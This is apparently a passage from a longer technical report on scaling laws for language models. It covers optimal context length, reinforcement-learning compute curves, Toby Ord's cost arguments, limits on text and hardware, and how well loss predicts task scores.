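A developer with a fixed compute budget has to weigh context length against model size and the amount of training text. Beck and colleagues found that as the context grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the best transformer for a given budget became markedly smaller and trained on fewer tokens, because attention took a growing share of the compute. For xLSTM, the best model size fell only slightly and the best amount of text rose a little. The usual compute estimate, 6 × N × D for N parameters and D training tokens, leaves out attention, so a developer who relies on it for long sequences will choose a model that is too large.

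Because losses at different lengths weren't comparable, that study could not show which length was best. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) studied that question in *Navigating Scaling Laws*, using transformers trained on Wikipedia and books. They measured how the loss fell with compute at several context lengths, and during training they switched the model to whichever length was then reducing the loss fastest per unit of compute. Short contexts were best at the start and longer ones later. Switching reached the same performance with up to 40% less compute than keeping one length throughout.

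This is evidence that the best context length grows with compute, at least within a training run. It also means that the optimum is a schedule of lengths, which supports the common practice of extending the context late in training.

In TWIML AI's *Recurrence and Attention for Long-Context Transformers with Jacob Buckman*, Buckman, a co-founder of Manifest AI, discusses the ratio of the computation a model does with its parameters to the computation it does with its stored context. By the formula above, that ratio was 72 to 1 for a model of GPT-3's width with 2,048 tokens of context. An even split would need 147,456 tokens. The ratio is useful for spotting designs that may be lopsided, but it doesn't measure how much the extra context lowers the loss.

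The figures already given allow a rough estimate of the best context length for a fixed compute budget. The exponent Xiong and colleagues measured implies that lengthening the context by 1% removes about 0.51% of the context-dependent loss. Each token also takes more compute, so the same budget allows less training. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, losing 1% of the training compute raises the reducible loss by about 0.18%. The best length is the one at which the two effects cancel. The table gives the result for a model of GPT-3's width that uses full attention and the same context length throughout training.

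| Text | Best context at GPT-3's budget | Best context at GPT-4's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 13,000 tokens | 22,000 tokens |
| Books | 55,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |

The estimate for web pages at the smaller budget is not far above the 8,192 tokens that most developers use. The best length grows with the budget because the gain from further compute shrinks, but it grows slowly, not quite doubling for about 64 times the compute. Larger budgets also allow wider models, which the table leaves out and which would increase the best length further.

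Near the optimum, context length has little effect on the loss. On web pages, doubling the context from 13,000 tokens would raise the loss by less than 0.001 nats. The estimates are accurate only to within a factor of a few, because they combine a law fitted to DeepMind's text with gains measured on Meta's models.

Experiments give the trend some support. In the small GPT-2 runs described earlier, the best context length rose with the amount of training text, which normally grows with the budget. But when Uzunoglu and colleagues kept the amount of text fixed, they found the same best length at every model size, so a larger model alone may not be enough to change it. None of these experiments measured the best length over a wide range of budgets, as Hoffmann's team did for model size.

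## Longer contexts in reinforcement learning and at run time

A longer context can also help after pretraining, by giving a model more room to work on a problem. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, about two operations per parameter. If it answers immediately, it can use only that much computation to choose the first token of its answer, however hard the problem is. If it writes out its reasoning first, each extra token adds another pass through the network, and later passes can build on the tokens already written. A model with 8 billion parameters uses about 2.2 × 10^14 operations to write 14,000 tokens of reasoning and 5.1 × 10^14 to write 32,000. The context length limits the total because the problem and the reasoning must both fit in the window.

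Models learn to use long reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt each problem many times and a program checks the answers.

Jones's question in 2020 was about the loss on the next token, whereas the measure in reinforcement learning is the share of problems solved. The model also generates the extra tokens itself, so the shortage of long documents matters much less. An earlier chapter of a novel lowers the loss because it contains information the model would otherwise lack, but a model's own reasoning adds no information about the answer to a maths problem, because the question already determines it. The entropy of the answer is therefore zero from the start, and reasoning can reduce only the divergence, the part of the loss that comes from the model's own shortcomings.

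### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

The first large systematic study of how reinforcement learning scales came from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one processor. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 maths problems, from which they held out 1,000 for testing. After every 100 training steps, the model tried each test problem 16 times. The share of correct attempts is the pass rate, R, and the team fitted it with

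R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the starting pass rate. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at A, the asymptote or ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the rise is.

The ceiling is the level at which a given model stops improving under a given training method. Unlike the entropy of text, which no model can beat, it can move when the method changes. In an early version of the set-up, calculating the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

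To test the S-curve formula, the team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and continued training to 100,000. The pass rate closely followed the forecast, which had a ceiling of 0.645. A power law fitted to the same stretch gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out more of the early results lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74, while the S-curve still gave 0.645.

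Far above C_mid, the S-curve becomes a power law, and the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks as C^−B. B was 1.70 for the long training run, so ten times the compute would close about 98% of the remaining distance. In pretraining, by the corrected Chinchilla constants, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss. Reinforcement learning with fixed settings therefore improves quickly and then almost stops improving. According to the fitted curve, the long training run had already made about 98% of its eventual gain, so further progress would have to come from a change that raises the ceiling, A.

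### From 14,000 to 32,000 tokens

Khatri and colleagues compared their standard generation limit of about 14,000 tokens (12,000 for reasoning and 2,000 for the written solution) with a limit of 32,000. The table shows the result alongside those of two other changes to the same standard run.

| Run | Fitted ceiling (A) | Compute for half the gain (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 14,000 tokens, 768 answers per update | 0.610 | 2,542 |
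| 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| 2,048 answers per update | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

With the longer limit, the model needed more than four times as much compute to make half its eventual gain. The fitted constants imply that after 8,000 GPU-hours, the standard run had made 90% of its eventual gain and the 32,000-token run only 34%. A developer who compared the two at that point would have chosen the standard, shorter limit. The longer run later overtook the shorter one on the held-out problems and on separate tests. The constants imply that it did so between 20,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours, depending on the starting pass rate.

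The team concluded that a longer generation length raises the ceiling, and the forecast made halfway through the 32,000-token run was correct. However, the difference in ceilings was small, at 0.035. Three repeats of the standard run gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015 either way, and the team used 0.02 as its margin of error. The difference exceeds that margin, but it comes from a single run at the longer limit.

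The gap may also have causes other than longer reasoning. In the standard runs, the limit usually cut off up to about 5% of answers, but in the run with the higher limit the share soon fell below 2%. Unfinished answers are normally wrong, so much of the 3.5-percentage-point gain could have come from letting the model finish. Using more answers per update also raised the ceiling just as far without a higher limit, although the answers did get longer on average. A larger model raised it nearly three times as far.

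Earlier in 2025, the Chinese developers of the model Kimi k1.5 had reported a similar benefit at greater length. They extended the context in reinforcement learning to 128,000 tokens, and performance kept improving as the context grew. To reduce the computation required, they reused parts of earlier attempts instead of generating every long answer from the beginning. Their result suggests that the benefit continues beyond 32,000 tokens, but continued improvement is weaker evidence about a performance ceiling than a fitted curve that correctly predicts the rest of a training run.

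### Later tests of the curve

An independent test gave mixed support for the S-curve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model once on maths alone and once on maths and programming. They fitted both the S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The two formulas were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included programming flattened as the S-curve predicted.

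A straight line can't continue forever, because no pass rate exceeds 100%. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) treats the line as the part of the S-curve before saturation, which would mean the maths run had not yet reached the bend. If so, a developer who sees steady progress can't tell from the curve how close the ceiling is. Cheng and colleagues limited answers to 16,384 tokens in all their training, so their runs test the shape of the curve but not the effect of answer length.

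They also found that forecasts were reliable for maths but less so for programming and planning. Khatri's team had tested its forecasts on problems from the same source as the training problems. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, by Tan, Geng and colleagues, had done the same for models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Accurate forecasts on familiar kinds of problem may be weak evidence that forecasts will be accurate on other tasks.

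Cheng's team offers a partial explanation for why a ceiling might exist. They sorted the model's solutions by strategy, such as searching every possibility or reducing the problem to a formula. In 16 attempts at a question, the original model used 3.24 strategies on average, and the trained model used 2.66 (after adjusting for answers whose strategy was unclear). About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 attempts, though the original model probably used some of these strategies too rarely for them to appear in so few attempts. If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose better among strategies it already has, the gains should run out once it chooses well.

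In that case pretraining would help set the ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports that the fitted ceiling could be predicted from the pretraining loss. It could test this only in models with 20 million parameters, which are far too small to show whether the result holds for large ones. If the result holds more widely, a lower pretraining loss is worth more than it appears, because it also raises the level that later training can reach.

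### Long reasoning in a short window

Longer reasoning does not always require a longer context. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reason in rounds. In each round, the model writes out its reasoning, summarises it in a paragraph or two, discards the original and continues from the summary. The team trained it with a budget of 16,000 tokens but let it continue for up to 512,000 at run time, and its accuracy on a set of competition maths problems rose from 40% to nearly 70%.

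The model therefore kept improving at 32 times its training budget, with only a small part of its reasoning in its context at any moment. Models that reason in one unbroken passage usually can't do this. Wu and colleagues explain that training rewards only answers that finish within the limit, so the model learns to stop near it. If it continues, it tends to repeat itself. Earlier methods extended reasoning to about three or four times the training length before the benefit levelled off.

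*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) separates the two lengths in a similar way, by training a model to carry forward only the small amount of information it needs to continue. Memory use then stays constant as the reasoning gets longer, and computation grows linearly instead of quadratically.

A shorter context can even let a model do more work. *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes training a model to answer questions by searching for information over many steps. The reward hardly rose during training when every search result stayed in the context, but it rose steadily when the developers cut back what the model kept. In tests, the trimming increased the average number of tool calls from 29.5 to 54.9 and reduced the 95th-percentile context length from about 121,000 tokens to 28,000.

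Discarding text can also lower performance. *EdgeBench* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with contexts of 200,000 and one million tokens on 42 tasks lasting up to 12 hours. In both cases, the model could save notes and files outside the context. With the longer context, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Notes evidently replace much of a long context but not all of it, at least for a model that keeps them in the usual way.

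The length of the reasoning is harder to do without. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) argues that the number of different lines of thought a model can explore in one attempt is at most roughly proportional to the attempt's length. If so, wide exploration requires long attempts, but a model rarely produces very long ones by chance, so it has few to learn from during training. This may be one reason the 32,000-token run started so slowly.

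Longer reasoning is not enough to improve performance, however, and training does not always make reasoning longer. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) discusses earlier work in which forcing a model to reason for longer lowered its accuracy because its answers became more scattered. In an experiment in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model had to work within a short, fixed window. Its average reward rose from 0.142 to 0.509 while its outputs became 27% shorter. The model learned to waste fewer tokens, which delays the point at which a fixed window limits it.

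### Ord's case that the gains are expensive

Khatri's curves show how much a given model gains from training, but not whether training is a better use of compute than letting the model think for longer. In October 2025 Toby Ord argued that it usually isn't. He separated two benefits of reinforcement learning: better reasoning at a given length, and the ability to make good use of much longer reasoning. He found that when developers first turned ordinary language models into reasoning models, the first benefit was small and most of the gain came from the second. In his example, the reasoning was about 30 times longer.

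His main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show accuracy on a maths competition, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used at run time. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but each covers roughly a 100-fold range. Across that range, more run-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, so the slope for training is about half the slope for run-time compute.

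On a logarithmic axis, half the slope means that the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. If multiplying run-time compute by k gives some improvement, getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning takes k² times the training compute. Ten times the training compute therefore helps about as much as 3.2 (√10) times the run-time compute, and matching a 100-fold increase at run time takes 10,000 times the training compute.

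Ord checked this against later models. In a chart for o3, the successor to o1, accuracy rose at nearly the same slope, from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training. On other tests, o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had used about ten times as much reinforcement learning. Ord also found a threefold gap in tokens between o3 and GPT-5, but that comparison is not a real test because he had to assume that GPT-5 used another ten times as much reinforcement learning.

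Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Estimates by Andy Jones in 2021 and by Epoch AI suggest that using 100 times the pretraining compute, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times the run-time compute. By Ord's rule, achieving the same improvement with reinforcement learning would take a million times the reinforcement learning compute.

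These poor returns were still worth the money at first, because developers were spending so little on reinforcement learning. If it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, spending ten times as much on it raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining cost. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, as xAI's chart suggested it did for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones by nearly ten. Ord concluded that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were almost over and that longer reasoning at run time would be the main remaining way to turn compute into capability. Unlike training, which is paid for once, longer reasoning adds to the cost every time the model is used.

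### Replies on cost and on the slope

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that more run-time compute often seems to be the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve with enough reasoning, and that reinforcement learning opens up new tasks largely by making longer outputs useful. Its main objection is that the cost falls over time. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months.

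Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of capability generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. The fall could slow, because very small models may never acquire broad skills, and benchmarks tend to overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate large ones. This reply also answers only part of Ord's argument, because whoever wants the newest abilities still pays the high price.

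Run-time output can also become training data. After a large model solves a problem at great length, a developer can check the solution and train another model on it. A reader of Ord's essay objected that run-time compute therefore isn't a permanent burden, since some of it improves the next model. Training on such solutions works best where a program can check the answers, as in maths and programming. It also weakens the distinction between use and training, on which Ord's accounting depends, because the same tokens can count as both.

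The slope is uncertain. Epoch AI points out that Ord read it from a few points on charts without numbers, and that better training methods can change it. In Khatri's comparison of training methods, the best had more than twice the slope of an older one, though the comparison used much less compute than o1 or o3. If the slope in Ord's chart doubled, ten times the training compute would improve performance as much as ten times the run-time compute, closing the gap he found between them.

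Khatri's curves also have a different shape from Ord's line. In the standard run, going from 20% to 80% of the eventual gain took only about four times the compute, but performance then levelled off. The long, shallow line in OpenAI's charts could be a series of such curves, with OpenAI repeatedly raising the ceiling through better problems, longer outputs and new methods. If so, its slope reflects how quickly OpenAI found improvements as much as the return on compute alone.

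Higher costs for running models do not always mean worse returns either. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* observes that models now use more compute partly because they complete larger tasks, just as a longer job takes a person more work. A separate Redwood Research analysis covered the longest tasks that leading models complete half the time. It found that the models did these tasks for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share had not risen as the models improved.

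Together with Khatri's experiment, this makes it unlikely that longer reasoning only moves computation from training to use. The longer limit also increased the compute needed for training, but the model reached a level of performance that the run with the shorter limit was not going to reach. The measured improvement was small, and it was due more to the length of the reasoning than to the length of the context, since Wu's team got long reasoning from a short context window.

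Ord's estimate can still help a developer decide where to use additional compute. If the developer has used r units on reinforcement learning and expects users to use d units over the model's lifetime, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold takes another 9r units. Making every answer 3.2 times as long, which by Ord's rule helps about as much, takes another 2.2d. More training therefore takes less compute if r is less than about a quarter of d, or less than d with the steeper slope that Epoch AI considers possible. Even by Ord's estimate, a heavily used model can justify far more reinforcement learning than a rarely used one.

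## What further scaling needs in text, hardware and returns

Even with longer contexts, a larger pretraining run needs more text, more chips and funders who think the result is worth the money. A lack of any of these could stop scaling while the scaling law still holds. Grok 4's training run is the largest with a public estimate, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. About half of that went to reinforcement learning, but the total is a convenient baseline for considering what a run 10 or 100 times larger would need.

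### How much text there is

At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on D tokens has D/20 parameters, so C = 6ND becomes 6D²/20. The best amount of text for a given budget is therefore

D = √(20C/6).

This gives 1.7 trillion tokens at the 2020 limit, 41 trillion at Grok 4's compute and 580 trillion at 10^29 FLOP. The corrected Chinchilla constants give slightly less for the largest runs. The text needed grows with the square root of compute, so 100 times the compute needs ten times the text.

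Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared this kind of demand with the supply. They first expected developers to use up high-quality English text by 2024, and Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, cited that forecast as a reason for their experiments. A 2024 revision gives a later date, with public human-written text most likely to be used up in 2028, within a range of 2026 to 2032.

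The revised estimate puts Google's index at about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Common Crawl alone is estimated to hold 130 trillion tokens, about 300 times the figure nostalgebraist used in 2020 to argue that text would run short soon after GPT-3. Even if only a tenth of it is worth training on, that is still about 30 times the 2020 figure.

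Much web text is of little use for training. From filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers can use 10% to 40% of it after removing duplicates without making the model much worse. They also assumed that training on the text several times makes it worth three to five times as much. The two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens, enough for a compute-optimal run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Many developers train smaller models on more text than is compute-optimal because small models are cheaper to run. With five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, the text would be enough only for a run of about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, a size they expected developers to reach a year sooner.

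Waiting for people to write more will not help much, because web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold, according to figures cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Hiring writers would not help much either. Villalobos's team calculated that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

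Private text is more plentiful. The same team estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens. But using this text would violate people's privacy, its quality is probably lower, and it is split among competing companies. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Nostalgebraist had suggested images as another source, but the team estimated that existing images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and video to 1,350 trillion, and concluded that neither was large enough to prevent a shortage.

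A total also doesn't show shortages of particular kinds of text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists good code, mathematics, medicine and languages other than English as areas where text is already scarce. Long documents are also scarce.

### Reading the same text again

One full reading of a training set is called an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for as many as 1,500 epochs. They then extended the Chinchilla law so that a repeated token counts for less than a new one. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of repetitions after the first reading, the training text is worth

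D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

fresh tokens, where the fitted constant R* is about 15. The table shows what this implies.

| Times the model reads the text | Worth, in readings of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

A fourth pass over the same text is still worth about 85% as much as a pass over new text, while a fortieth is worth 8%. In the most direct test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens once. The team called such differences negligible. At a loss of 2 nats, however, 0.5% is 0.01 nats, about as much as a 64-fold longer context would lower the loss on web pages.

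Scarce text also changes the best split of compute. Extra parameters lose value faster than extra passes over the data, so the law gives a smaller optimal model, trained for more epochs, than Chinchilla's does. With 25 billion distinct tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla-optimal one achieved a lower loss.

Muennighoff's team also tested nostalgebraist's 2020 expectation that code would help only with code. They replaced some of the ordinary text with Python programs, in ten proportions. At best, adding code helped as much as doubling the text, even though all the tests were in natural language, so the expectation was too pessimistic.

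These results make a shortage of text look less serious than the forecasts suggest. Suppose a developer had 100 times Grok 4's compute but only 41 trillion distinct tokens. A compute-optimal run would use 410 trillion tokens, so each would be repeated ten times. By Muennighoff's formula, that is worth about 320 trillion distinct tokens. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, the repetition would raise the loss by about 0.001 nats, while the extra compute would lower it by about 0.026, so repetition would cancel only a few per cent of the gain.

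That estimate applies the formula to runs millions of times larger than any used to fit it. The formula also leaves out the possibility that repeating text makes a model worse. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, using the standard settings, and found that the loss eventually rose as they added epochs or parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff's team had also seen such failures, for instance in models trained for 44 epochs, but left most of them out when fitting the formula.

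Kim's team prevented the harm with stronger weight decay, a setting that discourages a model from memorising its text by pulling parameters towards zero. Their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. The loss then fell steadily as the models grew. The team improved the results further by training several models separately and averaging their predictions (an ensemble). The table gives the best loss they estimated for each method, and how much more text the standard method would need to match it.

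| Method, with 200 million distinct tokens | Best loss (nats) | Text the standard method would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings at the best model size | 3.75 | 1 times |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Ensemble of unlimited number and size | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations to models and ensembles of infinite size. The best ensemble the team trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the standard method given 3.75 times as much text. The standard method already repeats its training text, so repetition cannot multiply these gains further.

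The team repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens. For all three methods, the loss fell at nearly the same rate as the amount of text grew, and towards nearly the same floor, between 1.89 and 1.96 nats. If that is right, the better methods would keep their advantage at any scale but would not lower the floor, as one would expect if the floor is a property of the text. The team acknowledged that four amounts of text are limited evidence for this.

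Saving text this way takes a great deal of compute. By the usual estimate, training those five models took about 11,000 times as much compute as a compute-optimal run on 200 million tokens. The same multiple of Grok 4's compute would be more than 10^30 FLOP, so frontier developers cannot apply the full method to all their text, though they can apply it to small, valuable collections. Kim's team took an existing model with 3 billion parameters and trained eight copies of it on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together the copies averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens.

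### Text written by models

Models can also write ample training text, but it is less clear how useful that text is. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But when one generation of models trains on the output of the last, rare kinds of text tend to disappear and the results become more uniform. Villalobos and colleagues described the evidence on such training as mixed. Results were best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the output, and they were unsure whether the success would extend to ordinary prose.

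Kim and colleagues found that training on generated text helped even when the text was not checked. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on their 200 million tokens and had it generate text with no prompt. They then trained a new model of the same design from scratch on a mixture of the real and generated text. The new model clearly beat its teacher, matching the loss of 3.43 that stronger weight decay alone would reach only with a model of unlimited size. With an ensemble of eight models as the teacher, a single small model reached 3.36.

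The teacher was trained only on the 200 million tokens, so its text could not have contained new facts. The team's explanation, based on earlier theory, is that the new model combines what the teacher learned from the text with what it learns itself, much as an ensemble does. On this account, generated text helps a model learn more from a fixed collection, whereas a checked solution to a previously unsolved problem would add new information. Mixing in real text also mattered, because it kept the new model from drifting away from human writing. These experiments used very little text, and they do not show how many fresh tokens a generated token would replace in a frontier run.

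### Keeping millions of chips busy

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* treats compute as effectively unlimited, since developers can always add chips or train for longer. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how large a training run can get by adding chips if it has to finish within three months.

Developers can divide a training run among chips by giving each chip different tokens, different layers, different parts of a layer, or different "experts" (in models that use only some of their parameters for each token). In every case, the chips must exchange results, and each chip must also fetch numbers from its own memory. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to move one byte. To use it fully, a developer has to give it large blocks of work, each roughly the multiplication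 of two 900-by-900 matrices. Spreading the same run over more chips makes the blocks smaller, until the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

In simulations of such runs, H100s fell below 80% of the speed a single chip can sustain once a run reached about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or 40 times Grok 4's compute. The older A100s fell below that level at 3 × 10^28 FLOP. The newer chip does no better because its calculating speed increased more than the speed of its memory and connections. Larger runs are still possible, but each additional chip contributes less.

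Delays set a firmer limit, because some steps must happen in order. Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, and each parameter update needs the result of the last one. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed a model with 100 blocks of layers, each requiring two multiplications forward and two backward, with a delay of at least 9 microseconds per multiplication. One update then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips the developer owns, so three months allow about 2.2 billion updates. At 4 million tokens per update, the model reads 8.8 quadrillion tokens, which is enough for 440 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Such a run would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, and a larger one could not finish in three months.

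Text would run out long before that. Villalobos's team estimated that the whole web, including the parts search engines cannot reach, contains 3.1 quadrillion tokens.

Both hardware limits depend heavily on the batch size, the number of tokens used for each update, because the largest possible run grows with its square. Enlarging the batch only helps while the extra tokens make the update more accurate. A model that already predicts well needs more examples to find its remaining errors, so the useful batch size grows as the reducible loss falls. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that it grows as C^(1/6), where C is training compute. The developers of an early DeepSeek model had measured C^0.33 instead, which would move the point where efficiency falls from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought this optimistic, but their estimate is a rough guide at best, because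 changing one exponent can shift it by five orders of magnitude.

Better hardware would help less. If every delay were a tenth as long, H100s would stay efficient up to 10^29 FLOP. If all the chips had the fast links that normally connect only the eight in one machine, the limit would be 4 × 10^29 FLOP. With both improvements, it would be 5 × 10^31. The calculation ignores chip failures. It also ignores attention, which is reasonable for the short context windows of most pretraining but not for full attention over very long ones.

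Money and electricity may limit scaling sooner. At the 2024 rental price of about $3.50 an hour for an H100, the two researchers put the cost of 10^30 FLOP at more than a trillion dollars. At the same rate, a run 100 times the size of Grok 4 would cost at least $50 billion. It would occupy 6.4 million H100s for three months even at full speed, and at 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 4.5 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. Newer chips do more computation per watt, which reduces both figures. Villalobos's team noted that American grids were already struggling to supply data centres and that new transmission lines take years to plan and build.

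### Why each improvement costs so much more

A developer who can find the text and chips must still decide whether the model will be worth the price. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord argued that the scaling laws are discouraging on this question. He defined accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. On the 2020 compute curve, which has an exponent of 0.050, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. The number of parameters grows as the 13th power and the amount of text as the 11th. Ord observed that in computer science, even a problem whose resource needs grow as the third power of its size is near the upper end of what people normally call manageable.

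Ord found the same pattern in the GPT series. GPT-3 was a visible improvement on GPT-2, and GPT-4 on GPT-3, but each took about 70 times the compute of the one before. In most activities, people would expect 70 times the resources to make a visible difference. By the estimates he used, better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given result by about three each year, but the next improvement still takes as many times more compute than the last. He also thought the Chinchilla results made matters worse, because their curve bends and the compute needed for each further gain rises even faster. He saw the laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

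The arithmetic is correct, but much of the result comes from the choice of measure. Ord's accuracy depends on the total loss, most of which is irreducible, so accuracy has a ceiling and progress towards it must look worse and worse. The reducible loss falls as C^−0.178 under the corrected Chinchilla constants, so the compute required grows as the 5.6th power of the improvement, and halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. One step in the GPT series, a 70-fold increase in compute, removes a little over half of it. These are large increases, but each further halving takes the same 49-fold increase, even as the model approaches the irreducible loss.

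Ord also argued that companies might sensibly pay for further scaling because the value of the useful work they sell could grow much faster than any technical measure of quality. A system able to do more than half of all human labour would justify enormous costs. If revenue grew faster than spending, we would expect a few companies to each invest as much as they could, which is roughly what the industry looks like. Each model's profits could then fund the next, until text, chips or electricity ran out.

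A small drop in a system's error rate can be worth a lot. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step wrong 1% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, it finishes 61%, and the longest task it can complete half the time grows from 69 steps to 138. People may pay far more for a system that can work alone than for one that needs constant checking.

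But this alone does not answer Ord. In the example, halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute. If that also halves the errors, the model can do tasks twice as long, and it would have to be worth 49 times as much for value to keep pace with compute. Investment can continue for a while even if value grows more slowly than compute, as long as the added value exceeds the added cost. But halving the reducible loss may not halve the errors that matter.

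### Whether a lower loss makes a better model

Loss predicts performance on tasks less reliably than the scaling laws for loss might suggest. Researchers who forecast test scores often assume that the score follows a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked this on 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) behaved that way. On the others, the scores were too scattered to fit, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse as the loss improved, or stayed low and then jumped.

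The 39% is the share of tasks on which progress was easy to predict, not the share on which larger models did better, since a sudden jump is also an improvement. Some of the irregular results may come from the way researchers ran the tests. On one set of yes-or-no questions, a trend appeared in the original study but not in a second study, because the losses of the second study's models covered too narrow a range. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in the original study but improved smoothly in the second, which offered more answer choices. The new analysis covers only these two groups of models, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods might make more tasks predictable.

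They also found that the text used to measure the loss can change the conclusion. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, another text collection. At the same loss on web pages, the two groups scored equally well on a test of choosing the right ending for a passage. When the loss was measured on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at the same loss. On a test of questions about conversations, the change of text reversed which group looked better. OpenAI's 2026 loss chart covers only the company's own code, so it is a weaker guide to progress on other kinds of text.

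Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied what determines these relationships, using more than 6,000 saved versions of models. For each, they compared the loss on one collection of text with the loss on another, or with the loss on the correct answers to test questions. The results followed

L_y = K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y,

where L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are their floors, and K and κ are fitted constants. As the model improves on one dataset, it improves on the other along a fixed curve.

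The training data had by far the largest effect on that curve. Two models of the same design, with 417 million parameters, had the same average loss of 3.58 on five collections of ordinary text. But their average loss on the correct answers to test questions was 4.04 for the model trained on educational web pages and 4.78 for the one trained on C4. The curve changed little with model size, optimizer settings or context length, or when Mamba, a recurrent design, replaced the transformer.

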